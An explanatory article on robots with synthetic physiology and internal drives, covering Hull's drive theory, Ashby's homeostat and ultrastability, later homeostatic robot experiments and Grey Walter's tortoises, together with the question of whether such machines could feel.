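# Robots with synthetic physiology and internal drives, from Ashby's homeostat to proposals for feeling machines

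## What it means for a machine to have needs, and what would count as affect

A robot with synthetic physiology has to keep certain internal quantities within limits, as an animal does with its blood sugar, and its behaviour depends partly on how far those quantities have drifted. Some are physical, like the charge in a battery, while others exist only as numbers in the robot's program. The field goes back to the late 1940s, when the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, an electrical device that changed its own wiring until it was stable, and the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled "tortoises" that returned to a hutch to recharge. Later researchers gave robots artificial hormones, models of their own bodies and, in some cases, living tissue.

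Their reasons differed. Some wanted a robot that could look after itself for long periods, while others wanted to test a theory of animal behaviour by building a machine that followed it. Both aims raise the harder question of whether, and in what sense, a machine running out of something it needs could be in a state like hunger. Psychologists use the word affect for states that are good or bad for their subject, such as hunger, pain and pleasure. The word covers both how a state steers behaviour (its functional role) and the experience of being in it, or feeling. It is easy to report evidence of the functional role as evidence of feeling.

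### Negative feedback and homeostasis

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and the room cools to 18. The thermostat compares its sensor's reading with the setting and switches on the heating. When the air warms and the sensor reads 20 degrees, the heating goes off. Engineers call this negative feedback, in which a system's output returns to it as an input and alters its activity in a way that shrinks the deviation. "Negative" means only that the response opposes the change. In positive feedback, the response pushes the same way as the change, and the change grows. A heater on a timer has no feedback, so it will keep warming a room that is already too hot.

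*Homeostatic medicine*, a medical review, lists four parts in a homeostatic loop: the variable to control, a sensor, a comparator and an effector, which makes the correction. In its example of blood pressure, receptors in the aortic arch and the carotid sinuses respond to changes in pressure, and a region of the brainstem processes their signals. The review adds that real bodies stack and nest many such loops, so a thermostat is a simplification even of a single organ.

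Homeostasis means keeping an internal quantity within limits by correcting deviations. The French physiologist Claude Bernard described the constancy of the body's internal environment in the nineteenth century, and Walter Cannon later coined the word. According to *Homeostasis*, a review of the concept, two papers from 1943 first linked the self-regulation of living animals to the negative-feedback systems that engineers design. Arturo Rosenblueth, who had worked closely with Cannon, wrote one of them with Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow. Wiener later named the study of control in animals and machines cybernetics.

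A set point is the value from which a system measures its deviations, such as 20 degrees for the thermostat. A machine's designer chooses its set point, so the value is known, whereas physiologists have to infer an animal's set point from how stable the quantity is. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* disputes that inference for blood calcium and blood glucose, two textbook cases. Roboticists who borrow the idea may therefore be building a simpler mechanism than the body has.

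The thermostat also falls short as a model of a creature with needs because the temperature it regulates is the room's. If the heating fails on a cold night, the occupants suffer, but the thermostat loses nothing it depends on.

### Deficits and drives

A deficit is the distance between a regulated quantity and its set point. A drive is a signal that grows with a deficit and pushes behaviour toward correcting it. The idea of a drive comes from the Yale psychologist Clark Hull, who published his drive-reduction theory in 1943 to explain both motivation and learning. For Hull, a need was a biological requirement such as food or water. Going without it produced a drive, which set the animal moving, and an action that coincided with a fall in the drive became more likely in future. *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949* put the principle in physiological terms, stating that a response gains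 strength when it occurs close to a drop in the receptor signals characteristic of a need.

Hull also described how the drive for food changes over time. Drawing on doctoral research by H. G. Yamaguchi, he proposed that it rises in a roughly straight line for the first three hours without food, levels off, climbs again to a peak at about 59 hours, and then falls back to the threshold for action at around 100 hours. He produced the late fall by multiplying two terms, one that grows with the hours of privation and one that shrinks from one to zero as the starving body weakens. The curve is a good reason to distinguish deficit from drive, because an animal needs food more after 80 hours than after 59, yet its drive is weaker.

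Hull treated the strength of a tendency to respond as the product of drive, habit strength, the intensity of the triggering stimulus, the size of the food reward and a factor for delay. If drive is zero, the product is zero, so a well-fed rat that knows its maze perfectly has no tendency to run it. When incompatible responses compete, only the strongest at that moment occurs. A habit acquired under one drive can also come partly into action under another.

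Roboticists mostly use something simpler. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, a survey of 52 papers, trace the drives in these systems to Hull but define a drive as the deficit itself, the plain distance between a set point *s* and a current level *h*. The drive of the whole robot is then a weighted sum:

D = w₁|s₁ − h₁| + w₂|s₂ − h₂| + …

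If a robot's battery should be at 100 per cent but is at 60, and its motors should run at 40 degrees but are running at 55, the deficits are 40 and 15, because an excess counts in the same way as a shortage. With equal weights, recharging comes first. If temperature has a weight of three, its term becomes 45 and cooling down comes first. The weights reflect the designer's judgement of what matters most, but some researchers estimate them while the robot runs, giving more weight to a resource that is hard to obtain so that the robot looks for it earlier. In the simplest version, the level of each quantity falls by a small amount at every time step and rises when the robot consumes the matching resource.

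Researchers often name these variables after feelings. In a controller by Sandra Gadanho and John Hallam, one of the earliest that the survey covers, "pain" rises with collisions, "restlessness" with lack of progress, and "sadness" with low energy. Moerland and colleagues remark that differences between papers' variables are usually a matter of labelling. The labels also don't affect behaviour, since a robot whose "hunger" was renamed "variable 3" would behave exactly as it did before.

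### Regulation, organisation and feeling

Since the name of a variable settles nothing, it helps to put three separate questions to any machine of this kind.

An experimenter can test whether a machine regulates an internal quantity by disturbing that quantity, say by draining some charge from a battery, and watching whether the machine restores it. A low-battery warning light does not regulate charge, because it signals the deficit without correcting it.

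Regulation also differs in how much of a machine's behaviour it organises. A phone that dims its screen at 20 per cent charge is regulating its energy use, but nearly everything else it does stays the same. Thirst changes much more of an animal's behaviour, including what it notices, where it goes and what it will risk. In *Emotions* (2004), Arbib and Fellous offered a usable criterion, defining a motivational system as one that evaluates the current state and adjusts the relative weight of the machine's different functions. Experimenters can test whether a robot has such a system by removing the internal signal, leaving the rest of the controller alone and seeing how much of the behaviour changes.

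A robot could regulate its charge and organize everything it does around that charge, and it would still be an open question whether the robot consciously experiences a deficit. Philosophers phrase this as asking whether there is anything it is like for the robot to be in that state.

Hull saw the gap early and was untroubled by it. Hull (1937), in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, set out six postulates about learning and derived thirteen theorems from them, among them that organisms will strive for goals. One corollary states that organisms will display disappointment. It rests on a theorem about behaviour alone: an animal that has learned to expect one reward and finds another in its place will respond to the substitute more weakly. Hull then imagined a machine of inorganic materials that obeyed the same postulates. It would have to show the same adaptive behaviour, he argued,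 and anyone who built it could say that purely physical means were enough to produce such behaviour. (He had already helped to build a modest start on it. Cordeschi (1991), in *The Discovery of the Artificial*, describes the circuits with which Hull and his collaborators imitated the conditioned reflex around 1930.)

Hull's postulates do not mention consciousness. He did not deny that it exists, but he had found no theorem that became easier to derive by assuming it. Dewey, in an introductory psychology textbook, describes Hull's drive as an uncomfortable state that the animal tries to get rid of. This is a natural way to read the theory, but the derivations work without the discomfort. That is a reason not to infer feeling from adaptive behaviour, though it does not show that feeling is absent. Hull hoped to extend his system to the highest forms of human conduct, so it would also cover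 people, who do feel disappointment.

### Why neither expression nor organisation settles the matter

The phrase "robot emotion" covers two things that Arbib and Fellous distinguished. One is emotional expression, the use of face, posture or tone of voice to communicate and coordinate with others. The other is emotion as a mechanism that organises behaviour through attention, learning and action selection (deciding which of several competing needs or behaviours to act on now). The two evolved together in animals, but an engineer can build either one alone. A tutoring program can show a sympathetic face without a corresponding internal state, and a robot that never meets a person can have the internal mechanism without a way to express emotion.

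For emotion that organises behaviour, Arbib and Fellous describe a controller that commits to a broad mode, such as feeding or fleeing, before choosing a particular action. A cat that has to flee must still decide whether to take the mouse along, and whether to climb a tree or go around it. Choosing the mode first is generally more efficient than weighing every possible action at once, but a quick commitment can rule out the best response, sometimes disastrously. They liken motivation to the biases that favour one group of strategies over another, and emotion to the way those biases interact with slower and subtler computation. They give anger in a traffic jam as an example of an emotion with no apparent use.

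Expression is weak evidence of feeling, because a designer can compute a fitting display from a table of situations. Arbib and Fellous consider appraisal theory, a psychological account of which evaluations lead to which emotions, a good source of algorithms for simulating the appearance of human emotional behaviour. They add that it leaves out the "heat" that biology gives to emotion in people. An internal state that organises behaviour is a more serious candidate for affect, since hunger does this in people and is also felt. But Arbib and Fellous wanted a definition of emotion that would apply whatever a system is made of and however it came about. They confined themselves to function because there is "no criterion" for saying that a robot has feelings, so even a robot that fully met their definition might or might not feel anything.

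Some people think that feeling is a certain functional organisation, so a robot organised in the right way would feel. They may be right, but they still have to say which organisation is the right one, and few would accept a single feedback loop. The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs, quoted at length in Cañamero's *Embodied Robot Models for Interdisciplinary Emotion Research* (2019), argues that duplicating our behaviour would not be enough. The robot would have to be situated in the world, and constituted internally, in ways relevantly similar to human beings. Deciding which similarities are relevant takes a theory of what feelings are. Cañamero, who has built robots with simulated physiologies for over two decades, warns against defining emotion as a list of features, building a machine with those features and then announcing that it has emotions.

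### Simulated and physical stakes

Neuroscience gave researchers a reason to look to the body. Moerland and colleagues report that Antonio Damasio proposed in 1994 that emotions result from bodily sensations, which tell the organism whether an event is beneficial or harmful. They add that he showed that people whose brain damage had impaired their emotional processing failed at work and in social life. This evidence comes from creatures that already feel, so it makes bodily regulation a plausible ingredient of feeling but does not show that regulation is enough. Even so, Damasio has since applied his account to robots.

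If the body matters, it also matters what a robot has in place of one. In one of the experiments that Cañamero describes, Lego robots moved about a walled arena with light and dark patterns on the floor. Each robot had two internal variables. It "fed" by stopping on the right pattern and "died" when a variable went outside its limits. But the patterns supplied no charge, and a "dead" robot's motors still worked. The death was an event in a program, and the experimenter could undo it by starting the next trial.

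A flat battery is different because it stops both the motors and the computer that was doing the regulating. The regulator depends on the quantity it regulates, as in an animal but not in a thermostat. This is still milder than starvation, because someone can recharge the robot and find it undamaged. A physical consequence is also not enough to make something a need. A torch goes out when its battery is empty, but it regulates nothing. Some cases fall in between, because physical contact causes damage that is only a variable. In a follow-up experiment that Cañamero describes, one robot recorded "internal damage" when something pressed its touch sensor, and it could "heal" in a nest in one corner.

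The weighted sum is the same whether the battery is real or simulated. Simulated quantities are often better for studying regulation and the organisation of behaviour, because an experimenter can speed up a robot's hunger or repeat its death as often as needed for the statistics. The difference may matter for feeling, however. One position is that nothing can be good or bad for a system unless the system can really fail; another is that a simulated deficit with the same role in the controller would do just as well. Most working robots do not test this disagreement, because engineers deliberately keep their survival from being at stake. Arbib and Fellous observed that robot design normally assumes a reliable power supply and leaves reproduction to factories, so a robot's tasks, rather than the conditions of its survival, define its place in the world.

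## Ashby's homeostat: a machine that rewires itself until it is stable

The homeostat, which Ashby finished in 1948, consisted of four identical electrical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that could swing from side to side. Its only function was to keep the four magnets near the middle of their travel. A thermostat similarly keeps a room's temperature steady, but only if someone has wired it so that cold switches the heating on. The homeostat could start with the wrong wiring and then change its own connections until the magnets came to rest.

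Ashby wanted to explain how an animal comes to behave well in situations its genes could not have provided for in detail. His example in *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) is a kitten whose reactions to a fire are chaotic at first and suitable later. He treated the kitten and the fire as one system, and took "adapted" to mean that the whole system is stable and keeps the kitten's essential variables within limits. He used "essential variable" to mean a quantity that must stay within limits for the system to survive.

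Ashby argued that a nervous system can change in the right direction with nobody directing it. Each change can be blind, as long as changes happen when an essential variable is heading out of its limits and stop when it is not. He called this ultrastability, and he built the homeostat as an independent check on his reasoning.

### The parts of the machine

Each magnet carried a wire that dipped into a trough of water. Electrodes at the two ends of the trough set up a voltage along it, so the voltage on the wire depended on where the magnet pointed. A valve (vacuum tube) converted this voltage into an output current roughly proportional to the magnet's distance from the centre. The current's direction depended on whether the magnet pointed left or right.

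Every unit sent its output to the other three and back to itself. The four currents arriving at a unit ran through four coils, which pushed its magnet with a force that depended on the sum of the currents. Each current first passed through a commutator, which set its direction, and a potentiometer, which set how much of it reached the coil. The sixteen connections each had a direction and a strength, making 32 settings in all. With some combinations of settings, the magnets moved to the centre and came back when Ashby pushed them away. With other combinations, each magnet's movement drove the rest further out, and they all moved away from the centre faster and faster.

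So far this is ordinary feedback with hand-set controls. Ashby made the machine ultrastable by sending some of the connections through stepping switches called uniselectors. Each unit had one uniselector with 25 positions, and each position gave the connections different values, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together allowed 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, its output became strong enough to close a relay. The uniselector then stepped to a new position every two or three seconds, regardless of whether that position was better, until the magnet came back inside the limit.

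*Design for a Brain* also gives the machine's equation of motion. If xᵢ is the angle of magnet i, one dot stands for velocity and two dots for acceleration, then

ẍᵢ = h(aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄) − jẋᵢ

Each a is the strength of the connection from one unit to unit i, and a negative value reverses the push. The constant h scales the force of the coils, and j is the drag on the moving magnet. The magnet's acceleration is therefore h times the weighted sum of all four outputs, minus j times its velocity. Without drag the magnets would never settle, whatever the connections. Heavy drag makes them lose their momentum almost at once, and the equation then reduces to a first-order one in which velocity, rather than acceleration, is proportional to the weighted sum.

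The equation describes a feedback loop that runs continuously from the magnets through the coils and back to the magnets. A separate loop acts only when a magnet is past its limit. It runs from that magnet through the relay and the uniselector to the a's, and it changes how the magnets will push one another from then on without directly moving them. Ashby added that, for an animal, the limit that triggers a change must lie inside the limit that kills, or the change will come too late.

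Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot, which keeps an aeroplane level by working the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on its wings. If someone connects the ailerons the wrong way round, the automatic pilot keeps increasing every roll. A homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but only until the deviation reached the limit. Its connections would then change until one set happened to level the plane. An engineer who wants to stabilise an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables has to adjust at least a thousand parameters, whereas Ashby estimated that an ultrastable one needs only about six things specified. The designer has less to do because the machine searches for a stable set of connections itself, but Ashby came to see the time this search takes as the most serious difficulty with the whole idea.

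### Reversals, a glass fibre and a trainer

In the simplest demonstration, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection by hand. The magnet swung away from its central position, the uniselector moved one step, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth brought the magnet back.

Ashby then arranged three units in a ring, so that unit 1 moved unit 2, unit 2 moved unit 3, and unit 3 moved unit 1. At first, pushing magnet 1 down sent magnets 2 and 3 down as well, and unit 3, whose connection to unit 1 worked in the opposite sense, pushed magnet 1 back up. When Ashby reversed the connection from 2 to 3, a downward push on magnet 1 sent magnet 3 up, which forced magnet 1 further down. The system was now unstable, and the uniselector on the connection from 1 to 2 stepped until stability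 returned. When Ashby pushed magnet 1 down again, magnet 2 went up and magnet 3 went down, because the uniselector had reversed the connection from 1 to 2 and so compensated for his change.

A ring of this kind can settle only if a push comes back around it in the opposite direction. Once Ashby had reversed one connection, no setting could last unless it reversed another. Ashby himself wrote that the adjustment may surprise a casual observer but is inevitable.

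Ashby saw a parallel in surgery on monkeys. More than thirty years earlier, Marina had detached two muscles of a monkey's eyeball and reattached them in crossed positions. After the wound healed, the two eyes still moved together. Ashby argued that muscles are part of the cerebral cortex's environment, so crossing them is the same sort of change as reversing a connection in the homeostat. He admitted that this explanation needs the extra assumption that losing coordinated vision excites the brain enough to trigger a change.

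Ashby also tested the machine with a complication that nobody had thought of when it was built. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. This made the machine unstable, and it stepped to new settings that were stable. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

In the "punishment" trial, Ashby acted as the trainer. He pushed magnet 1 and watched magnet 2. If magnet 2 did not move the opposite way, he forced magnet 3 past its limit, which made the uniselectors step. On the first two tests, magnet 2 moved the same way as magnet 1, so he forced magnet 3 over each time. On the third test, magnet 2 moved the opposite way, so he left magnet 3 alone. Magnet 2 responded the same way on the fourth and fifth tests.

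Ashby used psychological words carefully. He wrote that saying the trainer has punished the animal is equivalent to saying that the system's current settings make it unstable. His definition of trial and error begins with an organism that makes trials only when it is "dissatisfied" or "irritated" (his quotation marks). For the purposes of training, he treated pain as "some change which threatens to drive the essential variables outside their normal limits".

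That defines pain by its function. To show that the function is real, Ashby cites a 1949 report on a seven-year-old girl who was insensitive to pain. She had not complained of a fracture-dislocation in each arm, and she had crawled over seaside rocks until her hands and knees were raw. More than once her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. The case shows what a child loses when injury doesn't change her behaviour, but it gives no reason to think that a relay that changes a machine's behaviour causes the machine pain. Even the functional parallel is loose, since a magnet that stays at the end of its travel does the homeostat no harm. The magnets' positions were essential variables only because Ashby had assigned them that role.

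### Why a bigger homeostat would take for ever

A small calculation shows how the trouble arises. Take two heavily damped units, each connected to itself with a strength of −0.2, so that either one left alone drifts back to the centre. Unit 2 acts on unit 1 with strength a, and unit 1 acts on unit 2 with strength b:

ẋ₁ = −0.2x₁ + ax₂
ẋ₂ = bx₁ − 0.2x₂

Deviations in this pair grow or shrink at the rates −0.2 + √(ab) and −0.2 − √(ab). If a and b have opposite signs, the square root is imaginary, so the magnets swing back and forth around the centre, and the −0.2 makes the swings die away. If a and b have the same sign, the pair is stable only if √(ab) is less than 0.2. The pair is therefore stable exactly when ab is below 0.04.

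Now let a uniselector draw a and b at random, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Half of all draws have opposite signs and are stable. Of the rest, about 17 per cent are weak enough to be stable. Together that makes about 58 per cent, so the pair needs 1.7 draws on average. (With less drag, some of the swinging pairs would run away too, and the wait would be longer.)

Suppose there are ten such pairs, and that a failure in any one of them makes the machine draw new values for all ten. All ten must then succeed in the same draw, and the probability of that is 0.58¹⁰, or a little under half a per cent. The average wait is about 215 draws. At two or three seconds a draw, that is around ten minutes, which might be acceptable, but a hundred pairs would need about 2 × 10²³ draws. If each pair instead keeps its values once it is stable, and all ten pairs draw at the same time, they are all stable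 after about four rounds on average. If only one pair can draw at a time, they need about 17 draws in total.

Ashby worried that random search would take too long to find a setting that worked in many environments. Suppose a setting has a one-in-ten chance of working in any given environment, and finding one for a single environment takes a second. Finding one that works in three environments takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that works in twenty takes 3,200,000,000 centuries. "Success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure," he wrote. If people were like homeostats and had to get all their adult abilities at once from a single lucky setting, they would never grow up. Ashby also tested small sets of random connections for stability and concluded that large systems assembled at random are probably unstable, though he warned that the results "prove little".

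Ashby listed two further differences between the machine and a brain. First, the homeostat has no partial success. In the single-unit trial, the first three positions failed completely before the fourth worked, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. Second, a homeostat that has adapted to one environment and then to another has usually lost its first adaptation, so it starts from scratch when it returns to the first environment.

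His remedy was to divide the system into parts that adapt separately, so that later successes do not destroy earlier ones. He worked an example with a thousand variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any second. If all must succeed at once, the wait is about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If they succeed one after another, it is about half an hour. Ashby's own figure is eight minutes, because he multiplied by the probability where his formula divides by it, but the error barely affects the comparison. If they all proceed independently, it takes seconds. A system built this way can also be partly adapted.

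He had some evidence that animals contain such parts. If an experimenter feeds a sea anemone on one side of its mouth, alternating meat with filter paper soaked in meat juice, the tentacles on that side accept both for eight or ten trials and then take only the meat. When the experimenter moves to the other side, the tentacles there accept the paper and have to learn separately.

Completely independent parts cannot coordinate, though. When a learner driver changes gear, the car veers toward the pavement. A skilled driver can change gear without disturbing the steering, but still has to coordinate both with everything else on the road. Ashby therefore looked for a compromise in systems whose variables stay constant for periods of time. While a variable is constant, it passes no changes on, so the system temporarily separates into parts that can rejoin later. The 1948 machine did not work this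 way, since each of its units acted directly on all the others.

Battle (2014), in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, used a homeostat of the classic design to control a simulated robot and found that the homeostat took longer to reach equilibrium with more units and less time with fewer internal connections. Robots that have recovered quickly from damage used models of their own bodies to guide the search, which the homeostat could not do.

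### Robots that recover from inverted vision

In experiments published in 1962, the psychologist J. G. Taylor studied a human counterpart to the crossed eye muscles. A person wore spectacles that distorted his field of vision, and his behaviour gradually adapted to them. Taylor explained the result with Ashby's theory. In 2000 Ezequiel Di Paolo reproduced a minimal version of the experiment with simulated robots, each with two light sensors, two motors and a small network of artificial neurons.

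In Di Paolo's robots, the essential variables were the activity levels of the network's neurons. A neuron's connections changed only when its activity went out of bounds. Neuroscientists call such change plasticity. Di Paolo produced the robots by artificial evolution, selecting over many generations for those that could approach one light after another while keeping their neurons within bounds. The robots evolved with normal vision, and he then swapped their left and right sensors.

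At first the robots could no longer approach the lights. In most cases the swap drove neurons out of bounds, which triggered changes in the connections. After a long period of failure, the robots began to approach lights again. They had never encountered inverted vision during their evolution, so they could not have been selected for coping with it. They also eventually recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

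It is less clear why bringing neurons back within bounds should bring a robot back to the light, since neurons could presumably stay within bounds in a robot that sat still in the dark. Di Paolo's robots did both because he had selected for both at once. If a disturbance spoiled a robot's steering without pushing its neurons out of bounds, nothing would start the repair. Ashby had similarly needed to assume, in the case of the monkey's eyes, that failure at the task would disturb whatever triggers change.

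In *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, Santos, Husbands and Froese (2010) studied how to keep an old adaptation while acquiring a new one. Their simulated agent had a three-neuron network, and they swapped its sensors every 250 simulated seconds over a life of 15,000 seconds. They also bred agents for the ability to adapt, rewarding those that failed under inverted vision in the first half of life and succeeded in the second. Their recovery is therefore less surprising than that of Di Paolo's robots, but the researchers were more interested in what happened inside the network.

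When Santos and colleagues first inverted the best agent's vision, the agent kept turning and made little progress. It improved over about 10,000 seconds, until it could approach the light with either normal or inverted vision. Its neurons then stayed within their bounds when it switched between the two conditions, so a single arrangement of connections worked for both. The agent could still reach the light under normal vision throughout, but the pattern of activity that produced this behaviour had changed.

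Ashby had seen something similar in a cruder form. When he repeatedly reversed one of the homeostat's connections, the uniselector stepped until it reached a position that was stable either way, and further reversals no longer moved it. In that trial it took only two positions, but the chance of finding one setting that suits every condition shrinks quickly as the number of conditions grows.

### Battle's mobile homeostat

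Ashby had imagined that a mobile ultrastable system, with its limits set in terms of brightness, would seek out well-lit places. With a red filter in front of its sensor, it would seek red places instead. Battle built a physical robot to test the idea and described it in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (2015), the year after his simulation. He used two homeostat units, one for each motor, and cut the connections between them, so one unit could affect the other only by moving the robot and changing the light that reached its sensors. The units were equations that the robot's computer solved as it went along.

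The robot used four photocells to detect the direction and brightness of a single lamp. Brightness was the main essential variable, and each motor's output also had limits so that it would not jam at full speed. Every three seconds the robot checked its essential variables, and if one was outside its limits, the robot drew new connection strengths at random. Battle counted a set of connections as stable if it lasted a full minute. He also used ordinary programming to make the robot back away for a second if it bumped into the lamp. If it strayed too far, it was programmed to return to a fixed distance before trying new connections.

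In many of the stable solutions the robot found, it spun on the spot. Battle called these degenerate and pointed out that staying put is often the easiest way to keep the light constant. He was more interested in a solution in which the robot circled the lamp in reverse, taking about 6.7 seconds per lap, and the light never fell below the minimum. He analysed that orbit in detail but did not report how often the robot found one. His experiment shows that Ashby's scheme can work in a physical robot, but not that it does so reliably.

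A robot that spins in place has met every condition its designer set. The designer did not require it to travel, and the light did not recharge it or benefit it in any other way. The spinning may look like a failure because people expect a creature that likes light to go somewhere, but the requirement to keep brightness within limits described that expectation poorly.

### Is the homeostat a passive machine?

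A homeostat at rest does nothing until something disturbs it, and Grey Walter likened it to a sleeping animal. In 2013 the journal *Constructivist Foundations* published a debate about whether this matters. Stefano Franchi, in *Homeostats for the 21st Century?* (2013), argued that researchers had borrowed Ashby's techniques, including ultrastability, but not his more controversial view of life. Franchi thought Ashby's work leads to a picture of living things as passive and heteronomous, meaning governed from outside. He considered the picture worth exploring, although it conflicts with the work of philosophers and biologists who treat autonomy as the mark of life.

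Tom Froese, in *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive* (2013), accepted this reading of the homeostat but rejected it as a theory of life. He argued that living beings are actively directed toward goals, and that computational approaches have failed to produce lifelike agents because they assume behaviour is governed from outside. If he is right, improving the homeostat would not make it lifelike.

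Two other commentators thought Franchi had misread Ashby. Inman Harvey, in *Standing on the Broad Shoulders of Ashby* (2013), argued that an organism can be active while the quantity it regulates stays steady. A person's temperature can stay at 37 degrees while the person runs for a bus. He also distinguished the mechanism, which has no purpose, from the organism it models, which has one. Matthew Egbert, in *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* (2013), argued that living things do not stay within their limits passively. In his view, Ashby was investigating adaptivity, which is related to autonomy but distinct from it, so a model of one need not be a model of the other.

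Part of the disagreement may come from people having different editions of *Design for a Brain* in mind. According to *Interpreting Ashby*, another of the commentaries, the second edition supports Franchi's reading while the first allows the opposite one, and neither presents the homeostat as Ashby's final account of the brain. The first edition does spend a chapter on what the machine cannot do. Scholars also dispute how much the study of autonomy owes to Ashby. Bich and Arnellos argue in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that his approach is radically incompatible with autopoietic theory, which defines living systems as systems that produce themselves. They were answering Froese and John Stewart, who had traced that theory's foundations to Ashby.

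Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks what would make a robot's dealings with the world meaningful for the robot, and looks for the answer in autonomy. He returns to his inverted-vision models and considers whether a habit might have an identity of its own, beyond the organism's. On that view, a robot could have something to maintain even if its body were never at risk.

Harvey's distinction holds up well against the machines. Battle's robot kept its light within limits while driving round and round the lamp, so Ashby's principle doesn't confine a machine to rest. But Franchi and Froese have a point about the 1948 homeostat, because nothing in it ran down. An animal that lies still gets hungry and eventually has to get up, whereas a magnet at the centre could stay there for as long as the current was on. Likewise, neither the light nor the motor outputs that Battle's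 robot regulated would have drifted out of limits by themselves, so spinning on the spot was a good solution.

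## Grey Walter's tortoises: hunger as a fading battery

Unlike the homeostat, Grey Walter's tortoises carried batteries that ran down as they drove, so a tortoise that never found a charger would eventually stop. Walter studied the brain's electrical activity at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, and he built the first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, in a home workshop with his wife and colleague Vivian. *The Grey Walter Online Archive*, a University of the West of England site, dates them to between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949 and describes them as rather unreliable. In 1951 Walter's technician, Bunny Warren, built six better ones, three of which appeared at the Festival of Britain.

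Walter could not build a model with as many parts as the brain has cells, so he set out to test whether complex behaviour might come from the richness of the connections between parts rather than from the number of parts. Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), quotes his estimate that a thousand elements can be joined in about 10 to the power of 300,000 ways. That is roughly the number of combinations if each possible one-way link between two elements can be either present or absent. For two elements, A and B, Walter listed seven modes: neither is active, only A is active, only B is active, both are active independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other. In the last mode, he reasoned, the behaviour would alternate between A's type and B's.

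### Two valves, two relays and four patterns

A tortoise had three wheels. The front wheel drove and steered, with a motor for each, and the steering motor could turn it full circle but in only one direction. A photocell at the top of the steering column always faced the way the front wheel pointed, and a shroud kept out light from other directions. The shell hung from a rubber mount, and if it touched something, or if the floor sloped too much, it shifted and closed a switch.

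The photocell fed the first of two valves, and the first valve fed the second, so the circuit amplified a change in light twice. The current through each valve also ran through the coil of a relay, a switch that an electromagnet operates. Each relay sent power to the driving motor when it was on and to the steering motor when it was off. Relay 2 supplied full power. Relay 1 supplied about half, because its current had to pass through a small headlamp first. Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, gives the motor speeds that follow:

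| Situation | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | on | off | half speed | full speed |
| Moderate light | on | on | full speed | stopped |
| Bright light | off | on | full speed | half speed |
| Shell displaced | alternates | alternates | half, then full | full, then half |

In operating notes from about 1960, which Holland published in full, Walter gave each row a letter.

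In pattern E, the robot explores in the dark. The first valve passes its full current and holds relay 1 on, while relay 2 stays off. The robot creeps forward as its front wheel turns continuously, so it travels in loops and the photocell sweeps the whole room.

In pattern P, the robot approaches a moderate light. The light reduces the first valve's current too little to release relay 1, but the second valve amplifies the change enough to close relay 2. The steering motor stops, leaving the front wheel at whatever angle it had reached, and the driving motor speeds up. That angle is usually slightly wrong, so the robot curves away until the photocell loses the light. Scanning then starts again, and when the photocell next faces the light, the robot is heading more nearly toward it. The error shrinks with each repetition, although Walter admitted that the process often looks clumsy.

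A faint, distant light stops the scanning only for a moment, because a capacitor between the valves passes on changes in brightness much better than steady levels. The robot moves a short distance toward the light and goes back to scanning. A second connection, without a capacitor, keeps relay 2 closed when the light is stronger, so the robot moves farther each time as it gets nearer. Walter compared this with the way living things stop responding to a faint stimulus but keep responding to an intense one.

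In pattern N, the tortoise turns away from a bright light. A lamp is four times as bright at two feet as at four, and as the tortoise approaches, the light becomes strong enough to release relay 1 after only one stage of amplification. The steering motor then runs at half speed while the driving motor stays at full speed, and the tortoise swings away. A lamp that attracts a tortoise from across the room can therefore repel it at close range.

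Pattern O deals with obstacles. When an obstacle moves the shell, a switch connects the output of the second valve back to the input of the first. Each valve drives the other, as in the last of Walter's seven modes, and the relays flip back and forth about once a second, so the robot alternates between the motor settings for darkness and those for bright light. By Walter's figures, it spends about a third of the time steering hard and pushing gently, and the rest steering gently and pushing hard. While the valves oscillate they cannot amplify light, so a stuck robot is not drawn toward a lamp. The oscillation also lasts a little longer than the contact, which helps the robot get clear.

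Only this switch changes a tortoise's wiring, and Walter decided its effect in advance, whereas Ashby's machine selected its new connections at random. Even so, the patterns combined in ways he had not designed. If lightweight objects lay between the robot and a lamp, it pushed them aside as it approached, wandered off when the lamp became too bright, and then returned. Over time it cleared the floor, sometimes leaving the objects in a row against the wall, and so appeared to be tidying up.

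### What the photographs confirm

Walter photographed Elmer and Elsie in a dark room with candles on their backs, leaving the camera's shutter open so that the candlelight traced each robot's path on the film. Holland compared the surviving photographs with the captions and descriptions that Walter and his institute left. The loops of pattern E and the long runs of pattern P are easy to see.

Pattern N, the avoidance of bright light, is harder to find. One photograph shows Elsie approaching a lamp and then circling it at a distance. According to the caption, the robot is seeking the best level of light rather than the highest. But a tortoise whose photocell keeps losing the lamp will also circle it. Holland concludes that patterns P and E alone could have produced the path, in which case Elsie was failing to reach the brightest spot. The photograph is consistent with the avoidance of bright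 light, which follows from the circuit, but it is poor evidence that the avoidance worked.

In another photograph, Elsie starts midway between two candles, goes to one and then to the other. Walter presented this as a solution to the problem of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it stands exactly between two equally attractive meals. Elsie's scanning photocell breaks the tie by detecting one candle before the other. But Holland could find no light in the right position to explain the second half of the run.

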